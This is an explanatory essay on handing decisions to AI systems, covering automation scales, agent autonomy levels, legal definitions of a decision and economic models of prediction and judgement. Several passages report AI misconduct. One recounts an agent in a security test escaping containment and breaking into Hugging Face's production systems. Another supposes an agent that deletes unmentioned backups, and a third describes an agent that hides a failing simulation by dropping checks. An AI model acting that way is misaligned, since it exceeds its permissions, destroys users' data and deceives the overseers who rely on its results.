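# Delegating decisions to machines: what it means for AI to replace, support or shape human judgement

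## The parts of a decision and the ways a machine can enter it

Delegating decisions to machines means letting a computer system make, or help make, decisions that people used to make themselves. Lenders have done this for decades, using statistical scores to sort loan applicants. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now also read medical scans, rank job candidates and advise people on contracts and symptoms. Some are agents, programs that carry out whole tasks using software tools such as a web browser or a payment system, often without anyone approving each step. Engineers, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers study how these arrangements affect human judgement, but they disagree about when a machine has taken over a decision and when it has only informed one.

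Official definitions of AI already mention decisions. The OECD's *What is AI?* gives the definition that the organisation's member countries, mostly rich democracies, revised in 2023. It covers any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce "outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" that can affect a physical or virtual environment. The EU's AI Act, the bloc's general law on AI, lists the same four outputs in nearly the same words, and the European Commission's guidelines describe each of them. A prediction is an estimate of something unknown, such as the chance that a borrower will default. Content is text, images, sound or code. A recommendation is a proposed course of action that takes effect only if someone adopts it, and a decision settles a question about what to do. Most of the difficulty is in what people do with these outputs, which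 the list does not cover.

### One loan application

Suppose a baker asks a bank for £20,000 to buy a new oven. The baker is the decision subject, the person the bank is deciding about. Settling the request takes seven steps, though at a busy bank several of them happen at once.

The bank gathers facts, including the bakery's accounts, the baker's record with other lenders and the price of the oven. Software can fetch all this in seconds, but it can also leave things out. If the form has no field for the roadworks that kept customers away last spring, the loan officer sees a bad quarter without the reason for it.

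The next step is to make a prediction from the facts. A credit-scoring model compares the baker with past borrowers and estimates the chance of default at, say, 12%, but this estimate doesn't specify whether to approve the loan.

A decision also includes a set of options. The bank could lend the full sum, lend less, charge a higher rate, ask for a guarantor or refuse. If the officer's screen has only two buttons, approve and decline, it has ruled out three of these options before the officer decides.

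Valuing outcomes means working out how bad a default would be, how good a repaid loan would be, and for whom. None of this follows from the 12%. One bank may count only its own profit, while a cooperative lender gives some weight to keeping a bakery open and so accepts a risk that the bank turns down. Judgement is working out what matters in a case, and how much. A machine usually enters here through a cut-off. A rule that refuses everyone above 10% fixes a trade-off between bad loans and lost customers, whether a manager or an optimisation program picked the number.

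Choosing means answering yes, no, or yes on certain terms. The software may produce a recommendation for the officer or the refusal itself. Acting means carrying out the choice, such as by sending money or posting a letter. A computer can do this even when a person has done everything else.

Finally, somebody answers for the result. The baker may ask why, or complain to a regulator. Accountability means that someone has a duty to explain and justify the decision and may suffer consequences for it. Software can draft the explanation, but an AI system has no career or professional standing to lose, as DeBardeleben (2026) points out in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*. The consequences therefore fall on the people and institutions around it.

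The same 12% can play quite different parts in this story. It is support if the officer reads it next to the accounts, hears about the roadworks and lends anyway. The test is whether the officer could decide differently for a good reason, and would. It is replacement if the number settles the matter, as when the bank's system refuses every applicant above the cut-off. A signature does not change that. An officer who must click "confirm" on 300 refusals a day, with no power to reverse any of them, formally approves the decisions and makes none. (Even officers who do have the power may follow a machine's output against other evidence in front of them, a tendency that psychologists call automation bias.)

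Shaping is harder to see because it happens before the choice. The machine changes the options, framing, standards or values with which the person decides. The two buttons are one example, and a screen that shows the baker's name in red before the officer opens the file is another. Shaping can also be slower, as when an officer who has worked with scores for ten years comes to think of a good borrower as somebody with a high score. The officer is still free to say yes in all three cases.

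One system can replace, support and shape human judgement at the same time. Its role depends on what happens to its output, not on the type of output. If an automatic cut-off turns a prediction into an approval or refusal, the system has replaced the loan officer. Even a finished "decision" is only support when a credit committee reconsiders it on its merits.

In the ordinary institutional sense, to delegate is to give another party the authority to settle a matter within limits, while keeping the power to set or withdraw those limits. A bank's board does this when it approves automatic refusals. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, use the word more widely. For them, a person delegates by carrying a system's recommendation, interpretation or framing into a consequential decision with little checking, little comparison with alternatives, or less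 thought than they would otherwise have given it. Asking a chatbot for background information is not necessarily delegation, but a baker who asks one whether to take a loan and does as it suggests has delegated in this wider sense, without granting any authority or setting any limit. Nobody knows how common this is. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno acknowledge that most studies measure willingness or self-reported use, and few observe people relying on AI in decisions that matter.

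The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that 75% of financial firms were already using AI. According to The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*, 55% of the uses in that survey involved some automated decision-making. About a quarter of those were semi-autonomous, with people overseeing the critical or ambiguous cases, and only 2% of all uses were fully autonomous. The survey is two years old, and because it covered every use of AI in finance, it does not show how many loans machines refuse without human involvement.

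### Scales of automation

Engineers ran into the same question long before chatbots, and their usual answer was a scale. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles that search for objects and handle them. Their ten levels, in the form that later writers usually give them, run like this:

1. The computer offers no help, and the person does everything.
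2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out that suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and its own program determines whether the person hears of it.
10. It selects and acts with no regard to the person.

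A bank is at level 5 if an officer clicks to approve each loan, and at level 6 if its refusals go out at noon unless an officer objects. Engineers working on undersea vehicles in those years also used a simpler distinction between sharing control, where the person and computer work on the same task at the same time, and trading control, where the person hands the task over completely.

Later frameworks adopted the idea of levels. The best known is *SAE J3016*, the standard that grades driving automation. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting companies' AI agents by risk, traces its own levels back to the undersea scale.

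But the ten levels rank only how an option is selected and carried out. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore rates four functions separately: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and acting. A designer can automate each to a different degree. For example, suppose two banks both receive the baker's application.

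| Function | First bank | Second bank |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Officer collects accounts and rings suppliers | Software pulls accounts and credit file |
| Analysing it | Officer estimates the risk | Model estimates a 12% chance of default |
| Selecting a decision | Officer | Officer |
| Acting | Software releases the money | Officer makes the payment by hand |

For the choice itself, both banks sit at level 1 of the old scale, since no software offers either officer an option. Yet the officers are exposed to very different errors. If the credit agency has confused the baker with a bankrupt cousin of the same name, the mistake passes into the second bank's file and then into the 12%, and the officer there makes an unautomated choice based on false information. The first bank's officer, who has spoken to the suppliers, may well avoid that mistake, but a fault in the bank's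 payment software could send the money twice. Averaging the four rows into one number would also hide this difference, because the two banks would score about the same.

The four functions also have gaps. They treat listing options, valuing outcomes and choosing as one function, so the bank's cut-off has no row, and no row covers answering for the result. They leave room for shaping, at least implicitly, since Parasuraman and colleagues warned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity".

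Recent autonomy scales for AI agents are based on the user's role. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Its running example is an agent with a web browser, code editor and word processor, whose user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

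| Level | User's role | How the work goes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs; the agent suggests search terms or summarises on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and do tasks; the user can edit the agent's work or take it over |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for preferences; the user can comment or pause it, but may have no way to take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks for a green light only in specified risky situations |
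| 5 | Observer | The agent acts alone and the user can only monitor |

The model, the tools and the request are the same in every row. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as something the developer chooses, and a very capable agent can still have little of it. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has low agency and high autonomy.

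Feng and colleagues' approver has a narrower role than the similar-looking operator at level 5 of the undersea scale, who approves each action. The approver sees only the actions that somebody marked as risky in advance, and the rest go ahead without approval. Terms also vary between scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and measures, includes a scale that calls the AI the consultant at level 2, whereas Feng and colleagues use that term for the human at level 3.

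A single level is misleading for agents as well, because the same person can be close to an operator for the plan and not far from an observer for its execution within one session. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the person or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, what counts as done) and 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, which commands to run).

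### From scores to agents

Finance is moving from classical machine learning, the technology behind most credit scores, towards agents, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). A score appears once, at a known point, and an officer can look at it and ask where it came from. An agent makes a series of small decisions, with later ones building on earlier ones. If the bank tells an agent to prepare the baker's application, it might open the accounts, find the page for May missing, and either request it or estimate that month's income from card takings. It might then enter a transfer from the baker's mother as income or as debt, and pick some other bakeries for comparison. The officer gets a two-page summary at the end, without anyone having reviewed the individual choices as the agent made them.

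DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives the example of an agent assigned to rescue a physics simulation that keeps failing. The agent could add numerical damping, loosen a tolerance or drop a diagnostic check. Any of these might make the run finish while hiding evidence that the physics has gone wrong. Some such problems are obvious at once, but others show up only after many small decisions.

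DeBardeleben also describes a much larger, real case. In July 2026 an agent in an internal OpenAI security test escaped its test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions over several days. No human directed each step, but people had set the agent to pursue advanced exploitation, weakened its refusals and relied on containment that failed. He therefore rejects the description of a model that "went rogue".

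Ordinary use is less extreme, but it has the same structure. In the Anthropic sessions, each prompt set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at how people supervise these chains of actions. Claude Code requires approval for every action by default. Newer users switched to full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That seems fair, though the interruption rate doesn't measure how much users missed.

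Anthropic also sampled nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. The figure was 87% for simple tasks and 67% for the most complex, partly because approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Anthropic used its own model to make all these classifications from its customers' traffic, and customers may review the work later in ways the company cannot observe.

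Use of AI agents is growing fast from a small base. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of active users of Codex, OpenAI's agent, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that in May more than 70% of users gave Codex a task that would take a person over an hour. Yet fewer than 1% of everyday consumers use such tools, compared with 17% inside companies, according to Wharton Human-AI Research's *From Asking to Doing*.

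Surveys disagree about what firms allow their systems to do. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) covers a poll of 3,600 managers at companies with over $500 million in revenue. More than half said that their teams' AI either works within set rules without routine checks or completes entire processes without a person signing off. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) reports nearly the opposite, with every wholesale firm, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms in its survey limiting agents to looking things up. The difference is probably due in part to the questions. The managers' answers covered everything from chatbots to routine process automation, and software that follows fixed rules has run without approval for years.

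Opinion may also be shifting. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports two surveys by the technology outlet VentureBeat of firms that deploy autonomous agents. The share that let automated checks alone approve some changes to live systems, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. That is a large drop for one month, and some of it may come from differences in who answered. In the managers' poll, 37% said that AI had made it unclear who owns a decision, which bears more directly on delegation.

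## What counts as a decision, and whether a machine can make one

Managers who cannot tell who owns a decision may also disagree about what a decision is. When a bank's system refuses a loan, the operations manager may call the refusal the system's decision, the engineer may call it the result of a rule the manager approved, and a lawyer may doubt that anyone made a decision.

Four ideas of deciding are in circulation. On one, a decision is an act of mind. Others treat it as behaviour best explained as a choice, as an output that takes effect with nobody in between, or as an evaluation of a particular case. They rarely conflict over what people do, since a loan officer who turns down an applicant usually does all four things at once. With machines they come apart, as in these five cases:

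- A shop's card terminal rejects a type of card that the shop does not accept.
- A credit agency's software gives a loan applicant a score.
- A video service puts a film at the top of a viewer's page.
- A benefits office's system refuses a claim and sends the letter.
- An AI agent, told to install a program on a full computer, deletes a folder of old backups to make room. Nobody had mentioned the folder.

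### An act of mind

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, distinguished deciding from choosing in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). Deciding, in his sense, is calculation, so it can be programmed. Choosing takes judgement, which he thought computers could not have. He concluded that people should keep some tasks for themselves however good the programs became.

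Others who share his view of machines also refuse to say that machines "decide". For Hill, in *Articulation of Decision Responsibility*, a program only carries out decisions that people made elsewhere. It assigns values, evaluates expressions and jumps from one instruction to another, but it never chooses anything that the code left open. Hill tests this claim on some difficult examples. Trading programs can behave in ways that nobody foresaw, but somebody had decided beforehand to sell a stock once it lost a certain percentage. In deep learning, nobody writes the conditions, because the program adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs match a set of examples. But Hill argues that designers selected the examples and planned to look for regularities in them. The 2020 blog post *Algorithms Don't Make Decisions!* likewise argues that computation can never make a decision.

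If the program did not decide, someone else must have, at another time. In *AI as Mediator*, Williamson (2021) describes getting tired of being drenched and resolving to take an umbrella whenever a weather site forecasts more than a 30% chance of rain. Each morning he checks his phone and follows the rule. On his account, he remains responsible because he adopted the rule, and he cannot blame the phone if he gets soaked on a day with a 25% forecast. He can also check how well an explicit rule works, which is harder to do with a hunch.

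However, Hill traces an output to whoever designed the program, while Williamson traces it to whoever commissioned its use. If a bank buys a scoring model, Hill's account would put the blame on the vendor and Williamson's would put it on the bank.

Both versions also weaken when the rule does less to determine what happens in a particular case. The umbrella rule settles in advance what to do every morning. But training a model on old loans does not settle whether to refuse a particular baker, and telling an agent to install a program does not settle what happens to the backups. The people who started these processes may well be to blame for the results, even though they never considered the questions that the machine went on to settle.

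### The tax office's letter

Judges considered the mental account in an Australian tax case, although the machine involved was only a letter template. In November 2014 a Mr Pintarich owed the tax office A$1,156,787.72, of which about $335,000 was interest on late payment. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest, which the law allowed. An officer in Hobart, Mr Celantano, spoke to both men and then typed some details into a template for bulk letters. In the letter the software produced, the office agreed to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January, a "payout figure" that included interest. Celantano did not read the letter before it was sent. Pintarich showed it to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on the due date. The office later told him that the interest was still under review, and eventually cancelled only a small part of it.

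Pintarich argued that the office had already used its power to cancel the interest, and so could not decide the matter again. All three judges in the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) thought his reading of the letter was the natural one, but two ruled against him. They held that a decision to cancel interest requires both a mental process that reaches a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The letter was an outward act, but Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest. He wrongly believed he had no authority to cancel so much, and his note of the conversation recorded that the request was still open.

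The majority took this two-part test from a refugee case in which nobody doubted that the tribunal member had made up his mind. The dispute was over whether he had done enough to make the result final. The majority accepted that the test might not suit every issue and that the outcome might look unfair to Pintarich, but thought such a mix-up "unlikely to arise very often".

Justice Kerr dissented. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018), a commentary on the case, he accepted the two-part test as a fair description of what a decision usually involves, but doubted its use where software does the work and wrote that it might soon be "an artefact of the past". He would have asked whether the conduct fell within the agency's normal practices, and whether the world at large would understand the outward act as a decision. By that standard, Pintarich had received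 a decision, because Celantano was doing his job and had the authority, and nothing in the letter suggested that it was a mistake.

Kerr's best argument would apply even if no computer had been involved. Suppose Celantano had dictated a letter, a typist had got it wrong, and he had signed it unread. The office would not be allowed to disown that letter by pointing to what he had been thinking. A court's order is still a decision when it fails to express what the judge intended, and courts have procedures for correcting such slips. If officials could withdraw a decision by testifying about their state of mind, no one could safely rely on a letter from the government. Pintarich's bank had also relied on the letter in this case.

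The majority's ruling stood after the High Court refused leave to appeal that October, The Tax Institute (2018) reported. The Institute's commentator thought that asking whether a decision existed was of no practical help in running a modern tax system.

Nobody in the case claimed that software had decided anything, so the ruling does not directly cover full automation. But taken literally, the majority's test implies that the automatic benefit refusal is not a decision, because no mental process led to it. Parliaments can avoid this result by legislating. Kerr pointed to a 2011 Australian law on business names that treats a computer's decision as the agency's own. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note Automated decision making* (2026), advice for officials who commission new laws, refers to decisions "made by the automated system" and asks how people will be able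 to challenge the decisions that replace the automated ones.

Pintarich's case is awkward for anyone who favours the mental account on the grounds that it keeps people answerable. Hill and Williamson want to stop organisations from hiding behind their software. But in this case the tax office was released from its own letter because there had been no mental act.

### Behaviour best explained as a choice

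Hill argues that code leaves nothing open, but brains may leave nothing open either. The philosopher List (2024) builds on this objection in *Can AI systems have free will?*, and his answer also serves as a test of whether a machine can choose.

List sets three conditions. The system must be an intentional agent, meaning that it acts towards goals based on something like beliefs and desires. It must have alternative possibilities. It must also have causal control, meaning that its goals and representations make the difference to what it does. List judges whether a system meets these conditions by how people have to explain its behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "the intentional stance" for explaining behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires. List requires that this stance be indispensable for explaining what the system does, not just possible.

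This stricter requirement rules out simple devices. A mechanical description explains a thermostat's behaviour just as well as saying that it "wants" 20 degrees and "believes" the room is cold. List treats a chess computer in the same way. The computer compares the legal moves and picks the one that scores best, which looks like choosing, but one can also describe it as a fixed function from each position to the next.

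In the example of the agent and the backups, a complete account of the arithmetic inside the model would be true but would not help anyone who wanted to know why the agent deleted the folder. The useful explanation is that the agent was trying to install the program, represented the folder as redundant, and deleted it instead of compressing some logs or asking the user. An experimenter could also test List's condition of causal control by renaming the folder "only copy, do not lose" and running the task again. If the agent now spares the folder but still deletes others that it represents as redundant, then its representation of the folder made the difference. If an agent passed such tests, there would be good grounds for saying that it had made a choice.

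On determinism, List replies that what is possible depends on the level of description. Given the state of every logic gate in a machine, only one thing can happen next, but several things can happen when the same machine is described as an agent that needs disk space and has found three large folders. The same is true of people. Someone who dislikes alcohol still makes a choice when they order a soft drink, even though the order is predictable.

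One objection is that machines act only when somebody prompts them, so they play at most a minor part in a human action. List answers that a hibernating animal is still an agent when it wakes, and that a drone set to watch a coastline for months could respond to threats that nobody had defined in advance. That seems right, and the objection is already less persuasive now that some agents work for hours on one instruction.

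I would be more troubled by "indispensable" if a philosopher had to defend it to engineers, because what is indispensable depends on who is explaining. No human could write out the function that a strong chess program computes, and its opponents think about what it is trying to do. List concedes in a footnote that if one needs the program's objective to define the function, one may not have eliminated the choice. The verdict could also change while the machine stayed the same. If researchers found a short mechanical explanation of the agent's behaviour, the agent would no longer count as having chosen, even though the backups would still be gone.

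### An output that takes effect

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain the four outputs in the EU's definition of AI, which include recommendations and decisions. A recommendation might be a candidate to hire, whom a person then evaluates. The Commission writes that "if these recommendations are automatically applied, they become decisions." It defines a decision as a conclusion or choice that a system makes in a fully automated process, which produces an outcome without human intervention. This definition requires no theory of mind or explanation.

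On this account, the same ranking of candidates is a recommendation when a recruiter reads it and a decision when the software sends out the rejections by itself. Applying the account means checking whether a person handles the output before it takes effect, which is much easier than establishing what an officer was thinking or whether some explanation is indispensable.

The guidelines are less clear about predictions. The Commission states that the four outputs differ in their level of human involvement, and that predictions require the least. Yet a few paragraphs later, it describes decisions as involving no human intervention at all. The two passages may concern different stages, the first being how software produces an output and the second what happens between the output and its effect. But software can produce recommendations without help too, so this reading doesn't explain why predictions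 would require the least involvement.

Calling a decision a prediction does little harm in the guidelines. They are not binding, and they are meant to help determine whether a piece of software is an AI system, for which any of the four outputs is enough. The same labels could do real damage in a law that gave people rights only against decisions.

As a general account of deciding, this one is also very broad. The card terminal rejects a card without human intervention, and a turnstile does much the same. The Commission excludes such devices from its definition of AI because they follow rules that people alone defined and so do not infer anything, but that does not settle whether they decide. The account may also exclude too much, because a firm could try to turn all its decisions into recommendations by adding a "confirm" button. Preventing this requires a further test of whether the human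 involvement is meaningful.

### An evaluation of the case

UK data protection law gives people safeguards when an organisation makes a significant decision about them without meaningful human involvement, but it does not define "decision". The Information Commissioner's Office proposes a definition in its draft guidance on automated decision-making, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). A decision is a conclusion or outcome, reached after consideration or analysis, that may influence actions or engage someone's rights. It must involve some evaluation of personal information. Under this definition, a system that merely applies a simple rule already set by a human, such as a card terminal, is not making a decision of its own.

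The ICO gives one example of a system that makes a decision and one of a system that does not. If a business chooses in advance which payment cards to take, and its system accepts or rejects cards accordingly, the human has made the decision. A lettings platform that analyses a person's letting history, landlords' ratings, payment behaviour and "behavioural signals", and then allows or blocks the lease, is making a decision because it makes a judgement about the person.

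The line between decisions and other machine outputs matches what people have reason to contest. A customer whose card the shop doesn't take has no reason to contest the terminal's refusal, because it involved no assessment of the customer. A prospective tenant whom the platform rates as a bad risk may have a lot to dispute, such as a late payment that was the bank's fault.

But the line between rules and evaluations is not sharp. Suppose the platform's owner writes a points scheme by hand, with two points off for a late payment, three off for a poor rating, and no lease for anyone who scores below ten. The software is now applying a rule that a human has set, yet the applicant's position is exactly the same. The ICO may have used the word "simple" to exclude such schemes, but it doesn't say how simple a rule must be.

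In the ICO's example, a system uses profiling to evaluate whether someone is entitled to a benefit, and that counts as a decision. A simpler system might refuse everyone with savings above a fixed sum. The people who set the limit would then have made the decision, as in the payment card example, and the claimant might lose the safeguards just because the software was simpler. The ICO probably does not intend this, since it also lists refusing a benefit among decisions with legal effects.

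The ICO states that designing or building a system does not count as meaningful human involvement, because it happens long before any decision about a particular person. But setting the rule about cards also happens long before any particular customer arrives. The two positions are compatible if the card rule settles every case, while the design of an evaluating system leaves something for the system to work out. Much legal protection then depends on how much a rule leaves open.

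These points may still change. The ICO (2026) took comments on the draft from 31 March to 29 May. Lawyers writing in Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* expected the final guidance in the summer and a statutory code, which courts must take into account, no earlier than 2027. DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026) announced the handover on 30 September. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on AI in advertising, still described the regulator's guidance on automated decisions as "forthcoming".

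### Original and derivative decisions

In *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, Alrawashdeh (2023) also considers how much a rule leaves open, and distinguishes original decisions from derivative ones. An original decision calls for independent thinking, as when a sport's governing body writes the rules. A derivative decision tries to implement an earlier one, as when a referee applies those rules. A university makes an original decision when it sets admissions criteria, and its tutors make derivative ones when they judge which applicants meet them. Alrawashdeh admits that many decisions are a mixture of the two.

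The distinction is meant to trace responsibility. Suppose a young woman arrives at a hospital with chest pain. The guidelines treat patients of her age and sex as low risk, so the triage nurse puts her well down the queue, and she has a heart attack while she waits. If the guidelines were flawed, Alrawashdeh argues, the fault lies with whoever wrote them, because the nurse had a duty to apply them and did so correctly.

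Alrawashdeh argues from this that computers should make only derivative decisions, and only when these trace back to a person willing to answer for them. On this view, holding someone responsible means directing attitudes such as resentment or gratitude at them, which makes sense only if they are a moral agent who grasps moral reasons. A computer that has never felt pain cannot grasp why torture is wrong, so an original decision by a computer would leave nobody to hold responsible.

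The last step is open to doubt. Even if the agent made an original decision about the backups, somebody gave it permission to delete things, and Williamson would insist that we can resent that person for carelessness. Alrawashdeh does establish that the blame then has a different basis. People who write bad triage guidelines are at fault for what they told the nurse to do, whereas the user who let an agent delete files from a full disk is at fault for not telling it what was worth keeping.

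The distinction also does not match the ICO's. A referee who awards a penalty makes a derivative decision, but has to evaluate the tackle to do so. The same may be true of the lettings platform, if its owner has defined what makes a tenant risky and the software works out who fits that definition. So even when a decision is derivative and a person is clearly answerable for the policy behind it, the applicant may still deserve a chance to challenge it.

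### The five cases compared

The table shows whether, on each account, the machine has made a decision. The ICO itself rules on the payment card, the video and a benefit claim evaluated by profiling. The other answers come from applying each account's test to the case.

| Case | Act of mind | Best explained as a choice | Takes effect without a person | Evaluates the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal rejects a card | No | No | Yes, though the terminal is not AI | No, the shop decided |
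| Credit score | No | No | Only if a system applies it automatically | Probably |
| Video recommendation | No | Probably not | Yes for the page layout, no for what the viewer watches | Yes, but rarely a significant one |
| Automatic benefit refusal | No | Probably not | Yes | Yes with profiling, doubtful with a fixed rule |
| Agent deletes the backups | No | Probably | Yes | Yes, but data law covers it only if it concerns a person |

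The mental account gives the same answer for every machine, so it can't distinguish between them. It is useful because it prompts people to look for a human who decided something earlier. List's test does distinguish between machines, but the one that deleted some old files passes, while the one that refused somebody an income probably fails. A system's sophistication is a poor guide to how much it matters to the person it affects.

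The Commission's account can be applied to the video in two ways. As advice about what to watch, the video is only a recommendation, because the viewer can ignore it. But no human approved the order of the page, and that order has already taken effect by the time the viewer sees it. The ICO calls the service's choice of content a decision, but says it will not usually affect anyone enough to trigger the safeguards. It makes an exception for uses such as nudging teenagers towards unhealthy eating.

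### Where the word changes what people owe

A dispute is verbal if it disappears once both sides stop using the disputed word. Weizenbaum accepted that computers decide and Hill denies it, but they agree that computers calculate and people judge, so their dispute is verbal. Hill's complaint about journalists who write that an algorithm "decided" something is mostly verbal too, although such loose wording may lead readers to blame the program when they should blame the firm.

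Hill and List have a real disagreement about whether anything in a machine's behaviour has to be explained in terms of choice. For now, the answer doesn't change anyone's obligations. List holds that moral responsibility requires a capacity for moral thought as well as free will. In its November report, the UK regulator insists that organisations remain responsible for personal information when they hand the work to an agent. But Malcolm (2026), one of the regulator's directors, acknowledges in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* that agents acting for consumers raise new questions about how the law applies. Guidance on them is due in spring 2027.

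The Pintarich dispute was entirely about substance. The judges agreed about what the letter meant and what Celantano had been thinking, and even if they had never used the word "decision", they would still have had to rule on whether the tax office could go back on its letter. Pintarich paid $317,672 less than the total on his November account.

Whether a credit score counts as a decision also affects who is answerable to the applicant. If the score is only a prediction, the applicant's complaint about an automated decision is against the lender. The credit agency also has duties to the applicant if the score is itself a decision. The EU's Court of Justice held in the SCHUFA case that a score is a decision when lenders rely heavily on it.

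Lawmakers can also write rules that depend less on what counts as a decision. Holding Redlich's *OAIC Guidance And How Private Sector Organisations Can Prepare* (2026) explains that from 10 December 2026, Australian organisations must disclose in their privacy policies certain programs that make *or inform* decisions with significant effects on people. The *ADM Issues Paper* (2026) from the OAIC, the country's privacy regulator, gives the example of a spreadsheet formula that scores callers to a domestic violence hotline. If staff rely heavily on the scores to choose whom to call back first, the duty covers the formula, whether or not a spreadsheet can make a decision. A formula that only calculates a caller's age would not be covered.

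But there still has to be a decision for the program to inform. Australian law counts failing to decide as deciding, and the OAIC uses a fictional engineering graduate called Rafqa to test the limits of that rule. A job site promotes an opening mainly to men, because most of the firm's engineers are men, and Rafqa never sees the advert. The site's software evaluated her and the result took effect, although no recruiter considered her and no system sent her a refusal. The OAIC asked the public, as an open question, whether this was a decision. If it was not, the disclosure duty would not apply, and Rafqa would have little chance of learning that the job had existed.

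## Prediction and judgement: what is left to decide once the outcome is estimated

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb have developed a theory about the step from an estimate, such as the baker's 12%, to a yes or a no. They treat recent AI as a fall in the price of prediction, and ask how that changes the value of the other inputs to a decision.

The main task left is judgement, which Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) define in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* as working out how good or bad each action would be in each situation that might arise. This is narrower than the ordinary sense of the word, since it takes the list of actions and situations as given. In their example of card fraud, a bank that knows whether a payment is genuine will approve or refuse it accordingly. Only a bank in doubt needs to know how bad it is to turn away an honest customer compared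 with paying a thief. Finding that out takes time and effort, and in their model only a person can do it.

### A safe action and a risky one

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) set out a simple version of the theory in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*. A person chooses between a safe action, which always pays S, and a risky one, which pays R in a good outcome and r in a bad one, where R > S > r. Both outcomes are equally likely, and the average of R and r is less than S, so without more information the person chooses the safe action. A machine then reveals the outcome in advance with probability e. If it reveals that the outcome will be good, the person switches to the risky action and gains R − S. The expected payoff is therefore S + e(R − S)/2, which rises as prediction improves.

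Refusing a loan is safe for a bank but earns nothing. Suppose a repaid loan earns £1,000 and a default loses £5,000. If each applicant is equally likely to repay or default, lending loses £2,000 on average, so the bank refuses everybody. If it could predict perfectly who would repay, it would lend only to that half of the applicants and earn an average of £500 per applicant. Better prediction leads the bank to take more risks, because it can tell which ones are worth taking.

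The bank needs judgement to account for facts that the prediction leaves out. Some applicants bring a hidden opportunity, which makes a good outcome worth more to the bank, and others bring a hidden cost, which makes it worth less. Suppose one applicant in ten has relatives who own a hotel chain and would move their accounts to the bank if the loan went well, which would be worth another £4,500. Another one in ten is in a legal dispute that would cost the bank £4,500 even if the applicant repaid.

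Without any prediction, the bank refuses by default, so only good news can change its answer. An officer who always finds out about the hotels can lend to those applicants at an average gain of £250 each, or an average of £25 across all applicants. Finding out about the lawsuits adds nothing, because the bank would have refused those applicants anyway. With perfect prediction, the bank lends to everyone who will repay, with or without the hotels, so only bad news can change its answer. Spotting the lawsuits then saves £3,500 on one in ten of those loans, or an average of £175 across all applicants, while spotting the hotels adds nothing.

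Better prediction raises the value of judgement about hidden costs and lowers the value of judgement about hidden opportunities, so human judgement does not always become more valuable as machines improve. When a bank has a good model, a loan officer who is good at spotting promise in weak applications becomes less useful, while a colleague who is good at spotting problems in applications that look strong becomes more useful.

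The 2019 version starts with someone who doesn't know how good the result of the risky action would be in either situation. Prediction alone is then worthless, because the person wouldn't know what to do even if they knew which situation was coming. Combined with judgement, prediction lets the person think only about the situation that will arise, so each usually makes the other more valuable. But if thinking is so easy that the person would have worked through both situations anyway, each partly replaces the other.

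The two models also have different implications for how the machine should be designed. In the 2018 model, staff who are good at catching hidden costs can make it worthwhile to use a machine that offers more predictions and gets more of them wrong. In the 2019 model, better judgement makes accuracy more valuable relative to how often the machine offers a prediction. These results depend on how the economist models judgement, which is a reason to be cautious about applying them to a real bank.

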